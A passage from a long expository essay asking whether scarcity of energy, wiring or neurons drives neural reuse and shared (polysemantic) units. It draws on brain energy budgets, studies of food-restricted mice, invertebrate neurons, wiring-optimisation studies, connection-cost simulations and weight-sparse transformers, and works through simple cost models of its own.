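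In *The Leabra architecture*, a commentary published with Anderson's 2010 article, Petrov, Jilk and O'Reilly argue that a brain area's position is a poor measure of its evolutionary age, because many other things also vary from the back of the brain to the front. They also object to the word "reuse", which implies that each area once had a single original function. Showing that would take comparisons between species, and the imaging data come only from humans. A child develops many abilities at the same time, so an area might serve several of them from the start. If they are right, the convenience of reusing old circuits doesn't explain why areas have many uses, but that wouldn't strengthen the energy explanation.

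### What the brain's energy pays for

The energy argument might still be sound even if Anderson does not rely on it. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, put its power consumption at about 17 watts. Neurons get their energy by breaking down a molecule called ATP, and they use much of that energy to pump charged particles back across their membranes after each signal.

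Some of these costs depend on signalling. Others are fixed, in the sense that a neuron incurs them even when it is silent. One is the cost of maintaining the resting potential, the voltage across the membrane of a neuron at rest. Another is housekeeping, the general upkeep of the cell. Jamadar and colleagues give these shares for grey matter, which contains cell bodies and most synapses, and for white matter, which consists mainly of long insulated fibres:

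| Use of energy | Grey matter | White matter |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling | 70% | 18% |
| Resting potential | 20% | 58% |
| Housekeeping | 11% | 24% |

(The shares for grey matter add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Estimates of how grey matter divides its energy vary. Attwell and Laughlin estimated in 2001 that action potentials, the electrical pulses or "spikes" that neurons send, took 47% of the energy in rodent grey matter. The effects of the transmitter glutamate on receiving neurons took 34%, the resting potential 13% and the recycling of glutamate 3%. Their estimate left out the energy used for housekeeping. In the newer figures for grey matter, transmission at synapses takes 49% and action potentials only 9%.

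Reusing an area for a second task saves the fixed energy that a separate area would need. It does not obviously save signalling energy, because neurons still have to fire for each task. Suppose two tasks would each need an area that uses 100 units of energy, 30 of them fixed and 70 for signalling. Two separate areas would use 200 units, while one shared area would use 30 + 70 + 70 = 170, a saving of 15%.

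This calculation assumes that the tasks cause the signalling, but most of it apparently has other causes. Jamadar and colleagues report that deliberate mental work raises the brain's energy use by only about 5% above its resting level. The resting brain is very active, and some of this activity is related to memory and other functions not tied to the current task. If a second area would be just as active between tasks, nearly all of its energy use would be independent of the tasks, and sharing one area would save almost half of the total.

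The energy saved by reusing cortex depends on whether areas with fewer uses would also be less active, which we can't tell from the energy budget of the existing brain. Jamadar and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that a much less active brain would respond sluggishly when a task began. On that view, every separate area would need ongoing activity to stay ready, which makes a larger saving from reuse more plausible. But this work relies on models, and an area whose only task was rare might not need to be as ready.

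Communication between areas could also cancel part of the energy saving. Levy and Calvert (2021) estimate, in a figure Jamadar and colleagues repeat, that long-range communication uses up to 35 times as much energy as computation in local circuits. A shared area that has to exchange signals with distant partners for each of its tasks may therefore use more energy than a dedicated one nearby. Regions that link different subnetworks of the brain use more glucose than regions whose connections stay mostly within one subnetwork, but the relevant comparison is between one more active shared region and the several less active ones that would have to replace it.

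### Why costly spikes favour sparse activity

Theorists have made more progress on how energy limits affect firing. In *Energy Efficient Neural Codes* (1996), Levy and Baxter worked out how often neurons should fire to convey the most information for the energy they use. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003), Lennie estimated how much energy a spike uses in human cortex and concluded that the energy supply severely limits how many neurons can be substantially active at once, possibly to fewer than 1%.

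Take a neuron that is active with probability *p* and silent otherwise, independently of all the others. The most information it can convey, in bits, is its entropy:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is largest, at 1 bit, when *p* = ½. Let a silent neuron cost 1 and an active neuron cost *r*. The average cost is then

*E* = (1 − *p*) + *rp* = 1 + (*r* − 1)*p*

The information per unit of energy is *H*/*E*. It peaks where a small change in *p* raises the information and the cost by the same proportion, which means that

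*E* × log₂[(1 − *p*)/*p*] = *H* × (*r* − 1)

Writing out *H* and *E* and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves *r* log₂(1 − *p*) = log₂ *p*, or

*p* = (1 − *p*)^*r*

If an active neuron uses no more energy than a silent one, *r* is 1 and the best *p* is ½. If it uses 10 times as much, the best *p* is about 0.165, and if it uses 100 times as much, about 0.033. The table shows the results for a population that has to convey 100 bits.

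| Cost of an active neuron (silent = 1) | Best *p* | Bits per neuron | Neurons needed | Total energy | Total energy if *p* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.65 | 155 | 385 | 550 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.21 | 473 | 2,040 | 5,050 |

The economical population has more neurons, and each fires less often. At a cost ratio of 10, it has 55% more neurons than one whose neurons fire half the time, but uses 30% less energy. Costly activity by itself therefore favours spreading information over more neurons, which is close to the opposite of what premise 1 requires. But as the fixed cost of a silent neuron approaches the cost of an active one, the best solution shifts towards fewer neurons that fire more often.

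The model is at least consistent with the energy budget. At the optimum, the extra energy used by active neurons is about 60% of the total when the ratio is 10 and 77% when it is 100, while signalling uses 70% of the energy in grey matter. The comparison is loose because much of the signalling energy is used by the neurons that receive a spike. The model also assumes that neurons are reliable and independent, but real neurons are neither.

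Levy and Baxter's formula does not depend on what a neuron responds to. A neuron could fire 16.5% of the time because it represents one feature that is present in 16.5% of inputs, or because it responds to any of 18 unrelated features, each present independently in 1% of inputs. Both neurons are equally sparse and use the same amount of energy. The result therefore explains activity sparsity, but it is compatible with either specialised or polysemantic neurons.

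Energy costs may favor reuse indirectly. A neuron devoted to a feature that is present in 1% of inputs would fire less often than the optimum in the last two rows of the table, so it would convey little information for its fixed cost. Responding to other rare features as well would bring its firing rate closer to the optimum. But a spike from such a neuron would not identify which of its features is present. Other neurons would have to supply that information, and the formula does not include their cost.

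### Food-restricted mice

Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, changed the energy supply itself. They compared adult male mice that could eat freely with others whose food they restricted over two to three weeks, until the mice were down to 85% of their body weight. The researchers recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex while the awake mice watched a film of natural scenes. All the mice ate their fill before the recordings, so short-term hunger is unlikely to explain the differences between the groups.

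Excitatory inputs produced 29% smaller currents in these neurons in the food-restricted mice, which implies that reversing the currents took 29% less ATP. Imaging with a fluorescent ATP sensor confirmed that the cortex was using ATP more slowly. The neurons still fired about as often as those of the control mice because two other changes made up for the weaker currents. Their electrical resistance rose by 22%, so a given current changed their voltage more, and their resting voltage moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the spike threshold.

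As a side effect of these changes, the voltage varied more from one presentation of a stimulus to the next, and weak inputs that would normally have no effect sometimes triggered spikes. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to edges or stripes at a particular orientation. In the food-restricted mice, these neurons responded to a 32% broader range of orientations.

To see what was lost, Padamsey and colleagues tried to infer from the activity of many neurons which scene a mouse was watching. In food-restricted mice, scenes from very different environments were as easy to tell apart as in the control group, but similar scenes from the same environment were harder. Behaviour changed similarly. In a water maze, the mice had to swim towards one of two striped patterns to find a hidden platform. The food-restricted mice did as well as the controls when the patterns differed by 10 degrees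 and significantly worse at 7.5 degrees. At 5 degrees, the difference was not significant.

The food-restricted mice had much less leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases. Ten days of leptin treatment returned their orientation tuning and the decoding of similar scenes to control levels. So the coarser coding looks more like a regulated response to low energy reserves than a direct result of neurons running out of fuel.

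This is strong evidence that a mammal's cortex can give up precision to save energy, but much weaker evidence about sharing. A neuron with broader tuning responds to more values of one feature, such as stripes at 40 degrees as well as 30, which does not make it polysemantic. The share of neurons that responded to striped patterns was 71% in the control mice and 81% in the others, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.12). Even a clear rise would not have shown sharing, because this percentage doesn't measure how many kinds of stimulus each neuron responds to. A direct test would check whether hungry animals' visual neurons became more responsive to unrelated things, such as sounds or the rules of a task.

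The same neurons in the cortex kept firing at about the same rate, but their signalling used less energy and was less reliable. If a brain can save energy this way, a shortage need not push functions to share cortex. It might even discourage overlapping codes, since noise makes their features harder to read, though nobody has tested this in the mice. A modelling study, *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission*, similarly found that when resources are scarce, a network can save energy by weakening its synapses and tolerating more noise. But its model represents how strong a stimulus is, not which stimulus it is, so it can't show whether neurons would take on new features.

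The result may not hold for all mice, since *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, a follow-up from the same group, reported that the visual cortex was more resistant in females than in males. Two or three weeks of food restriction in an adult is also very different from an energy limit that lasts through development or over many generations, which is when most reuse would have to arise. So even if a direct test had shown no additional sharing in the mice, premise 1 could still be true of evolution.

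### Single neurons with several jobs

Animals with very small nervous systems come closer to a long-term shortage, and in some of them researchers can recognise the same neuron from one animal to the next. *Reuse of identified neurons in multiple neural circuits* (Niven and Chittka, 2010), another commentary on Anderson's article, collects several cases of reuse.

One example of neural reuse is the stomatogastric ganglion of the crab *Cancer borealis*, a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls muscles in the animal's gut. It produces one rhythm for chewing food and another for digesting it, and a neuron called VD takes part in both. In the pond snail, three connected neurons generate the breathing rhythm. One of them, RPeD1, is also necessary for learning, and removing its cell body can prevent the snail from forming long-term memories. In honeybees, a single neuron called VUMmx1 carries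 the reward signal when a bee learns about an odour and also has a role in more complicated kinds of learning.

Niven and Chittka link neural reuse to body size and suggest that it may be more common in small brains than in large ones. Many insects have evolved smaller brains, and natural selection favours small brains that use little energy. If neurons can join different circuits at different times, an animal that loses neurons can keep more of its behaviours. Distances in a small brain are also short, so connecting neurons from different circuits takes little wiring.

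This is probably the best argument that scarcity causes reuse, because a nervous system with few neurons resembles a network layer with few dimensions. But it concerns a shortage of neurons, and energy is only one possible reason for that shortage. The examples also differ in how much sharing they involve. Rathkopf's test requires the uses to be conceptually distinct, so the honeybee neuron may have only one use, since all its tasks involve learning from reward. The snail's two functions are also closely related, because the memories in those experiments were about breathing (the animals had learned to open their breathing holes less often). The crab's VD neuron is a better example because it serves two separate rhythms.

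Some sharing would occur however much energy an animal had, because behaviours that use the same muscles require overlapping sets of motor neurons, as Niven and Chittka point out. Two of their other examples fit Anderson's account better than an account based on energy, because the circuits involved look like old ones that happened to be available. In the tobacco hornworm, a moth, motor neurons that control a caterpillar's legs change shape during metamorphosis and then control the adult's legs. In the desert locust, neurons in wingless parts of the body can reset the rhythm of flight, possibly because they are left over from circuits that controlled limbs the locust's ancestors had.

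One circuit may also produce several behaviours because of changes in its chemistry. According to *Comparative studies provide evidence for neural reuse* (2010), a neural structure carries out an algorithm on its inputs, and chemicals that modulate neurons change its dynamics. Differences in this modulation can explain why similar structures support different behaviours in different species. This explanation is compatible with an energy shortage, but a small chemical change could give a circuit a new use even where neurons are plentiful.

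The larger problem is that Niven and Chittka do not compare how much reuse occurs in nervous systems of different sizes. It is far easier to notice that a neuron has two functions among 30 named neurons than among billions, so small animals would supply most of the known cases even if reuse were equally common everywhere. Their best example also comes from a crab, while their argument about shrinking brains concerns insects. A fairer test would compare closely related species with different numbers of neurons by counting how many distinct behaviours each matching neuron takes part in. If scarcity drives reuse, the count should be higher in the species with fewer neurons, provided the species have similar ranges of behaviour.

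## How connection costs affect reuse and specialisation

Premise 1 of the common-cause argument includes wiring as well as energy and tissue. Of these, wiring probably supports it least. In simulations with connection costs, networks mostly split into specialised clusters. Connection costs can still favour reuse when long connections between areas already exist, because a new ability can use them instead of requiring new ones.

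The idea that nervous systems economise on wiring is old. Santiago Ramón y Cajal, an early anatomist of nerve cells, argued that the branches of neurons are shaped to save space, time and matter, as Anton-Sanchez, Bielza and colleagues (2016) recount in *Dendritic and Axonal Wiring Optimization of Cortical GABAergic Interneurons*. On the modern version, the principle of minimal wiring, nervous systems keep the total length of their connections as short as their function allows. Longer connections take more material to build and more energy to maintain and use, and signals take longer to travel along them. If *c*ᵢⱼ is the number of connections between parts *i* and *j*, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them, the total length is

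*L* = Σ *c*ᵢⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ

added up over all pairs of parts. A nervous system can shorten *L* by placing connected parts close together, which changes the distances, or by linking mostly neighbours, which changes the connections. Most tests of the principle have looked at placement and taken the connections as given.

### How well brains place their parts

The best early result came from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, many of them in clusters called ganglia. Eleven ganglia can be arranged in 11!, or about 40 million, ways. Cherniak (1994), in *Component placement optimization in the brain*, reported that none of these needs less wiring than the worm's actual arrangement.

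The cortex is harder to test because nobody has good measurements of all its connection lengths. Cherniak, Mokhtarzada and colleagues (2002), in *Global Optimization of Cerebral Cortex Layout*, therefore counted the connected pairs of areas that do not share a border. For 39 areas of the cat's cortex, they drew three random samples of 100 billion layouts each, and no layout had fewer such pairs than the real one. But a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters good layouts and keeps the improvements, quickly found layouts with fewer, so the real layout is not optimal by this measure.

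Random sampling is a poor way to look for small reductions in wiring. Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006) showed this in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths*, using 95 cortical areas of the macaque and the 2,402 known connections between them. A random rearrangement moved more than 85 areas at once, and every one they sampled had at least 14% more wiring than the real brain. When they swapped just two areas, 29% of the swaps shortened the wiring.

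They then searched for the best layout using a method that makes small changes and, early on, accepts some that lengthen the wiring, so that the search does not get stuck. The table shows how much they could shorten the wiring without changing any connections.

| Network | Which parts could change places | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque, 95 areas | Any | 32% |
| Macaque, 95 areas | Only areas within 5% of each other's size | 12.5% |
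| Macaque, 18 prefrontal areas | Any | 10% |
| Macaque, 18 prefrontal areas, counting stronger connections as thicker | Any | 16% |
| Worm, 277 neurons | Any | 48% |
| Worm, 131 neurons in the head | Any | 49% |

The 32% is probably too high, because the calculation ignores how swapping the large primary visual area with one a twentieth of its size would push many other areas out of place. The 12.5% may be too low, because the size rule allowed only 4% of the possible swaps. Still, the real layout was not optimal in any of these versions. *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics* extends the test to people and finds a layout with shorter connections for every one of 280 young adults.

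The evidence for the worm is more mixed. In *Wiring optimization can relate neuronal structure and function*, Chen, Hall and Chklovskii (2006) calculated the layout that would minimise wiring for 279 of its neurons. Most of the calculated positions were close to the real ones, although minimal wiring alone did not explain why the neurons group into ganglia. This result is compatible with a possible 48% reduction in wiring length, because a few badly placed neurons can account for much of the extra length.

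The 48% saving also depends on which neurons the search can move. Kaiser and Hilgetag let any neuron trade places with any other, although a motor neuron has to reach its muscle and a sensory neuron its sense organ. *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network* (Gushchin and Tang, 2015) makes a fairer comparison by fixing the sensory and motor neurons and moving only the interneurons, which connect other neurons. Kaiser and Hilgetag did consider a related problem, that their data lacked the exact positions of synapses on muscles. They noted that fewer than 6% of the worm's connections go to muscles and thought the resulting errors were unlikely to eliminate the whole saving.

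Cherniak and colleagues also proposed that a small part of an optimal layout should look less optimal than the whole, because optimising the whole sometimes makes a part worse. Kaiser and Hilgetag found nearly the reverse in the macaque. A group of 11 prefrontal areas already had an optimal layout, but rearranging the larger group of 18 could shorten the wiring by 10%, and rearranging the full set of 95 could shorten it by 32%. The two teams used different measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But minimal wiring seems to explain the layout within a region better than the layout of the whole cortex, where the reuse of distant areas would matter most.

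### Why brains keep long connections

More than 10% of the macaque connections link areas over 40 mm apart, and the greatest distance between any two areas is 69 mm. To find out what these long connections contribute, Kaiser and Hilgetag built networks with the same positions and the same number of connections, but joined the nearest neighbours first. This cut total wiring length by up to 90%, but signals between distant parts had to pass through more intermediate steps.

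Each extra step adds delay and noise, and a single synapse may fail to release its transmitter 50 to 90% of the time. Kaiser and Hilgetag conclude that brains balance short wiring against short paths. They placed each brain's average number of steps on a scale from 0, the lowest their search could find with the same number of parts and connections, to 1, the highest. The real networks scored close to 0, while their wiring lengths were about halfway between those of the shortest and longest layouts.

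Networks with randomly placed connections scored between 0.01 and 0.02 on the same scale for steps. Almost any network without a strong preference for connecting neighbours has short paths, so a score near 0 does not show that natural selection minimised the number of steps. Most connections in brains are short, however, and a minority of long connections would explain why brains still have short paths.

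In their review *The economy of brain network organization* (2012), Bullmore and Sporns treat brain networks as a compromise between low connection costs and useful patterns of connection. They think that keeping these costs low can mostly explain many features of brain networks. But brains also have efficient communication, modules (groups of areas with many connections to each other and few to other areas) and hubs (areas with unusually many connections), some of which link densely to one another.

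*Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs* suggests how modules and hubs could arise together, using a model fitted to both the macaque and worm networks. The study varied the relative weight given to short wiring and few processing steps. Over a broad range of weights, the model produced modules similar to the real ones. Hubs appeared where the two aims competed, and some of them coincided with real hubs.

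Hubs are suited to reuse because an area that takes part in many tasks needs connections to many other areas. But a hub doesn't necessarily have many distinct functions, since it might do the same relay job for every task. The model therefore shows that a brain under pressure to save wiring can still contain areas suited to reuse, but not that the pressure causes reuse.

### Scattered areas and existing tracts

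Anderson predicts that the more recently a function evolved, the more widely scattered the brain areas it uses should be. A newer function has more existing circuits to draw on, and the useful ones may be anywhere. He reported that language, a recent function, uses more widely scattered areas than vision or attention does. Minimal wiring seems to predict the opposite, since putting the parts of a new function next to one another would take the least wiring.

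One reply is that a new function can use existing connections without adding wiring. Suppose a new ability needs the operations of areas A and B, which are 60 mm apart and already linked by a tract, a bundle of long fibres. A receives its input from 20 mm away, and B sends its output another 20 mm. Reusing both areas adds no wiring, although the new ability then uses 100 mm of connections. Growing copies of A and B 5 mm apart would add 45 mm of wiring if their input and output connections were also 20 mm each. Whether reuse saves wiring therefore depends on whether we count all the connections a function uses or only those it adds.

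Imaging studies measure how scattered the areas used by a function are, so scatter alone is weak evidence against economical wiring. The analyses of placement provide no evidence on this either, because they start from the existing connections and don't examine which functions use them.

The reply is weaker if no tract connects A and B, because reuse would then require a new 60 mm connection, compared with 45 mm for the local copies. In the macaque data, about 27% of the possible one-way connections between areas exist (2,402 of 8,930). Signals could take an indirect route, but that would add steps. Even where a tract exists, sending signals over long distances uses a lot of energy.

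These limits suggest a way to test whether saving wiring is a reason for reuse. If it is, newer functions should use scattered brain areas mostly where tracts already connected those areas before the function appeared. Researchers could look for the matching tracts in related species that lack the function. If natural selection instead picked the circuits with the most useful operations regardless of wiring, functions that use scattered areas should more often have needed new tracts.

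### Simulations in which connections are costly

In simulations, an experimenter can compare what evolves with and without a connection cost. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small networks to recognise patterns on a "retina" of eight pixels. Each half could show an object, meaning one of a set of target patterns, and the network had to answer whether both halves did. Its score was the percentage of the 256 possible inputs it answered correctly. The networks started out random, the better ones left more offspring, and random mutations altered the offspring's connections.

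In one condition, selection depended only on the score. In the other, it also favoured a low connection cost a quarter of the time. This cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations.

| Result | Selection for score only | Selection for score and low connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity *Q* (median) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
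| Median score | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The measure *Q* compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network with the same total number of connections. A higher *Q* means that more of the connections are inside modules.

A connection cost favours processing the two sides separately. A network with four intermediate units needs 32 input connections if each unit receives all eight pixels, but only 16 if two units receive the left half and two receive the right. This separation loses nothing, because the answer for one side doesn't depend on the other until the last step. Clune and colleagues found networks with perfect scores at every level of modularity, so selection for the score alone did not favour the modular ones. Among the perfect networks, those with the lowest connection cost were highly modular.

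The effect did not depend much on connection length. Making the cost depend only on the number of connections gave similar results, and so did scrambling the positions of the inputs. Even on a task that needed information from every pixel, deciding whether any four pixels were on, the networks with a connection cost were more modular than the others, though less so than on the divided retina.

The next experiment shows how specialisation can help reuse. Clune and colleagues took networks with perfect scores at detecting whether there were objects on both sides, and changed the task to detecting whether there was an object on either side. Networks that had evolved with a connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to reach a perfect score again, and those without one needed 65. When the task changed from "either" to "both", the medians were 12 and 222.5. A modular network can keep its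 left and right detectors and change only how it combines their outputs. In Anderson's terms, the detectors would keep their workings and acquire a new use.

Each network stopped answering the old question when it started answering the new one, so this is not quite reuse in the sense Anderson emphasizes. It is still closer to his picture than a network whose units all respond to both sides. A connection cost can make it less useful for units to share functions while making whole modules easier to redeploy. If cortex evolved this way, we would expect scattered specialised circuits that many tasks can use, and imaging would show the areas containing them as shared across tasks.

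Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues later found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) that a connection cost also leads to hierarchy among the modules. Without the cost, networks did not evolve a hierarchy even when the task had one. Hierarchical networks adapted faster even after the researchers controlled for modularity. However, the networks were very small and the tasks mostly divide cleanly into separate parts. It isn't known how many of an animal's tasks can be divided this way.

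### How modules can contain mixed neurons

Penalising connections does not always produce units with a single meaning. In spatially embedded recurrent networks, introduced in 2023, units feed signals back to one another and each has a position in three-dimensional space. The networks have to solve simple inference tasks with few connections, and long connections are penalised. These networks also formed modules, with some shortcuts that kept paths short. But their units had mixed selectivity, and units with similar functions settled near one another.

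Modularity is a property of the connections and mixed selectivity is a property of the responses, so the two are compatible. Whether they occur together probably depends on what the task requires. On the divided retina, the two sides matter separately until the last step. Now take a task in which an animal has to remember whether a goal is to the left or the right, and then press one of two buttons to move towards it. Let *g* be 0 if the goal is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. Let *o* be 0 if button A leads left and 1 if it leads right. Button A is correct when *g* and *o* are equal:

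| *g* (goal) | *o* (button A) | Correct button |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A |
| 0 | 1 | B |
| 1 | 0 | B |
| 1 | 1 | A |

No weighted sum of *g* and *o* can separate the A rows from the B rows, so the network needs units that respond to a combination of the two, such as one that is active only when both are 1. These units need inputs that carry both variables, and short wiring favours bringing those inputs together in one cluster. The rest of the network need not be involved. A module can therefore be specialised for a task while its neurons have mixed selectivity.

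On this account, the task determines which variables the network has to combine, and connection costs affect where it combines them. Mixed selectivity in these networks is therefore not good evidence that scarcity forces unrelated functions onto the same neurons, because the variables are closely related parts of one decision. It doesn't show superposition either, because a simple inference task probably has too few variables for the network to run short of dimensions.

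The effect of connection costs can also change during learning. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, recurrent networks with the layout of a human brain learned a cognitive task, and only networks with a spatial layout could predict activity in real brain scans. The layout had its strongest influence early in training. As the networks learned the task, they matched brain geometry less closely, which looks like the same compromise between cost and function that Bullmore and Sporns describe.

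### Language models with few connections

Connections in a language model have no physical length, but an experimenter can limit their number. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every part of the network and set the rest to zero, tightening the limit gradually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was not zero.

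They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when the activity of every unit outside the circuit was replaced with its average. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code about equally well. Removing only the units in a circuit severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

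In the circuit for quotation marks, one unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the model uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to predict the closing mark.

A limit on connections favours features that use few units. Suppose a feature is spread over *k* units, with *w* earlier units writing it and *r* later units reading it. If each writer and reader connects to all *k* units, the feature needs *k*(*w* + *r*) connections. With one writer and three readers, a feature on a single unit needs 4 connections, and one spread over ten units needs 40. Packing many features into overlapping directions usually means spreading each of them over several units, so a limit on connections discourages it.

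The experiment also distinguishes the effects of a shortage of connections from those of a shortage of units. When Gao and colleagues allowed fewer nonzero weights in a model of fixed total size, its circuits became smaller but it predicted code less well. When they kept the number of nonzero weights constant and made the model larger, its circuits became smaller and it predicted code better. The larger model had more units and fewer connections per unit, so its features were under less pressure to share units. In the toy models of superposition, by contrast, units were the scarce resource.

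Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones, and they had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Some sharing remained. In the circuit for quotation marks, the four main components had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit used only 9 of them. Some units responded to only one thing across all the training data, but others did not. In more complex tasks, features were still spread over several units that also served other functions, though much less than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues suggest either that a little superposition may be useful even when connections are scarce, or that much wider models would eliminate it. A circuit's small size doesn't show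 whether its units are shared, because the circuits for two tasks could both be small and still overlap.

Gao and colleagues limited activity as well as connections, allowing only a quarter of the units at each point to be active. The limit on connections has some effect of its own, because activity became more concentrated as they removed more weights. But the main comparison does not show how much of the difference came from each limit.

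Individual connections can also be shared, since one weight may take part in many circuits and do something different in each. A 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether people can describe what single weights do in one of the sparse coding models, a matched pair of sparse and ordinary models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had understandable roles, a far larger share than in the ordinary models. This suggests that limiting the number of connections reduces sharing of the remaining connections as well as of units.

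These models could add units freely, but a brain cannot, because every neuron uses energy even when silent. Connection costs may therefore produce a less sharp separation in a cortex, which also has a limited number of neurons, than in the sparse language models.

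## Which kinds of cost make sharing worthwhile

In the two-feature example, we counted only errors. To see how much the resources used by silent neurons matter, we can add a penalty for each unit.

### Prices on units and on activity

The calculation below, which does not come from the literature, adds two costs to the example of Shi and colleagues. Each unit costs *c* on every input, plus *e* on each input where it is active. Both costs are on the same scale as the errors, where missing a feature that is present costs 1.

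As before, each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the other, and the shared unit stores *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. The unit is active when exactly one feature is present. When both are present, they cancel and the network misses both. The table gives the average total cost per input, with numerical values for *p* = 0.05 and *e* = 0.2.

| Arrangement | Total cost | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.02 | *c* = 0.1 |
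|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unit for each feature | 2*c* + 2*ep* | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.220 |
| One shared unit | *c* + 2*ep*(1 − *p*) + 2*p*² | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.124 |
| One unit, one feature dropped | *c* + *ep* + *p* | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.160 |
| No units | 2*p* | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

When there is no penalty for having more units, sharing a unit between two features is never strictly the best choice, however heavily activity is penalized. The shared unit is active slightly less often than two dedicated units, but only because the features cancel when they occur together. Each time that happens, sharing reduces the activity penalty by 2*e* but adds 2 to the error, so it lowers the total only if *e* is above 1. In that case, activating a unit adds more to the total than missing its feature does, so having no units at all is better still.

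When units do have a cost, sharing is best if *p* is below ½, *e* is below 1 and

2*p*²(1 − *e*) < *c* < 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)

Below the lower limit, a second unit is worth adding because it removes the errors that coincidences cause. Above the upper limit, even a unit that serves both features costs more than it saves. For *p* = 0.05 and *e* = 0.2, the limits are 0.004 and 0.076.

Raising the cost of activity lowers both limits and brings them closer together. At *e* = 0.8 they are 0.001 and 0.019, so a unit cost of 0.02, which favoured sharing at *e* = 0.2, now favours dropping both features. Costly activity alone is a reason to represent less, but not to put two features on one unit.

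A general shortage of energy would presumably raise both costs together. Suppose an active neuron uses 10 times as much energy as a silent one, one of the ratios used earlier with Levy and Baxter's formula, so that *e* = 9*c*. As energy becomes scarcer, the best arrangement changes from two units to one shared unit when *c* reaches about 0.005, and from one shared unit to none when *c* reaches about 0.051. If the ratio is 100, the changes occur at 0.0033 and 0.0091. An energy shortage can therefore favour sharing, but it does so by raising the cost of silent neurons. The more of the energy budget goes to activity, the narrower the range of *c* over which sharing is best.

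### Units that cannot go negative

The shared unit in this example takes the value −1 for the second feature, which a firing rate cannot do. A neuron that only has positive values could use different levels instead:

*h* = *f*₁ + 2*f*₂

The levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 then stand for neither feature, the first, the second and both. Without noise, the network can read both features without error, but sharing requires more activity. If activity costs *e* per unit of *h*, sharing has an average cost of *c* + 3*ep*, compared with 2*c* + 2*ep* for two units, so sharing is better only if *c* exceeds *ep*.

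This condition means that sharing is worthwhile if a dedicated unit's cost of existing, *c*, is greater than its average cost of being active, *ep*. For the same *p* and *e* as before, *c* must be above 0.01, and it must be below 0.07 for the shared unit to be worth having at all. If *e* is ½ or more, no value of *c* makes sharing the best choice, whereas the unit with negative values could be the best choice for any *e* below 1.

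But the weight of 2 is arbitrary. Without noise, 1.01 would work just as well, because a perfect reader could tell 1 from 1.01, and the extra activity would almost disappear. With noise, the levels have to be further apart. A common approximation for neurons in the cortex is that the variance of the spike count across trials equals its mean, so higher firing rates are noisier. Levels are then about equally easy to tell apart when their square roots are evenly spaced, as with 0, 1 and 4.

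For the two features to be as easy to tell apart as each would be from silence in its own neuron, the code must be closer to *h* = *f*₁ + 4*f*₂. Levels 4 and 5 are then hard to distinguish. If the reader always interprets both as the second feature alone, it misses the first whenever both are present, which adds an error of *p*². The total is *c* + 5*ep* + *p*², so sharing is better than using two units only if *c* exceeds 3*ep* + *p*².

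| Shared unit (*p* = 0.05, *e* = 0.2) | Sharing is best when *c* is between |
|---|---|
| Can be negative | 0.004 and 0.076 |
| Cannot be negative, no noise | 0.010 and 0.070 |
| Cannot be negative, noise grows with activity | 0.033 and 0.048 |

The last row relies on a rough rule for noise, so it is not an estimate for real neurons. It also covers only one or two units. A population could avoid the high activity that many levels require in one neuron by giving each feature a different combination of moderately active neurons. Four neurons have six possible pairs, so they could represent six rare features with two neurons each. This saves two units but doubles the activity. Even ignoring the errors that arise when features coincide, it is better than six dedicated neurons only if *c* exceeds 3*ep*.

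### Hard limits and prices

Training usually does not penalize an artificial network for each unit it uses. But a fixed width has much the same effect as a penalty, because a unit given to one pair of features cannot be given to another pair.

Suppose a layer has to represent 100 pairs of features like the pair above, with *p* = 0.05 and *e* = 0.2, and each unit can serve at most one pair. Excluding the unit cost, the loss per pair is 0.020 with two units, 0.024 with one and 0.100 with none. The first unit given to a pair reduces the loss by 0.076, and the second by another 0.004. These reductions are the two limits on *c* from the first calculation.

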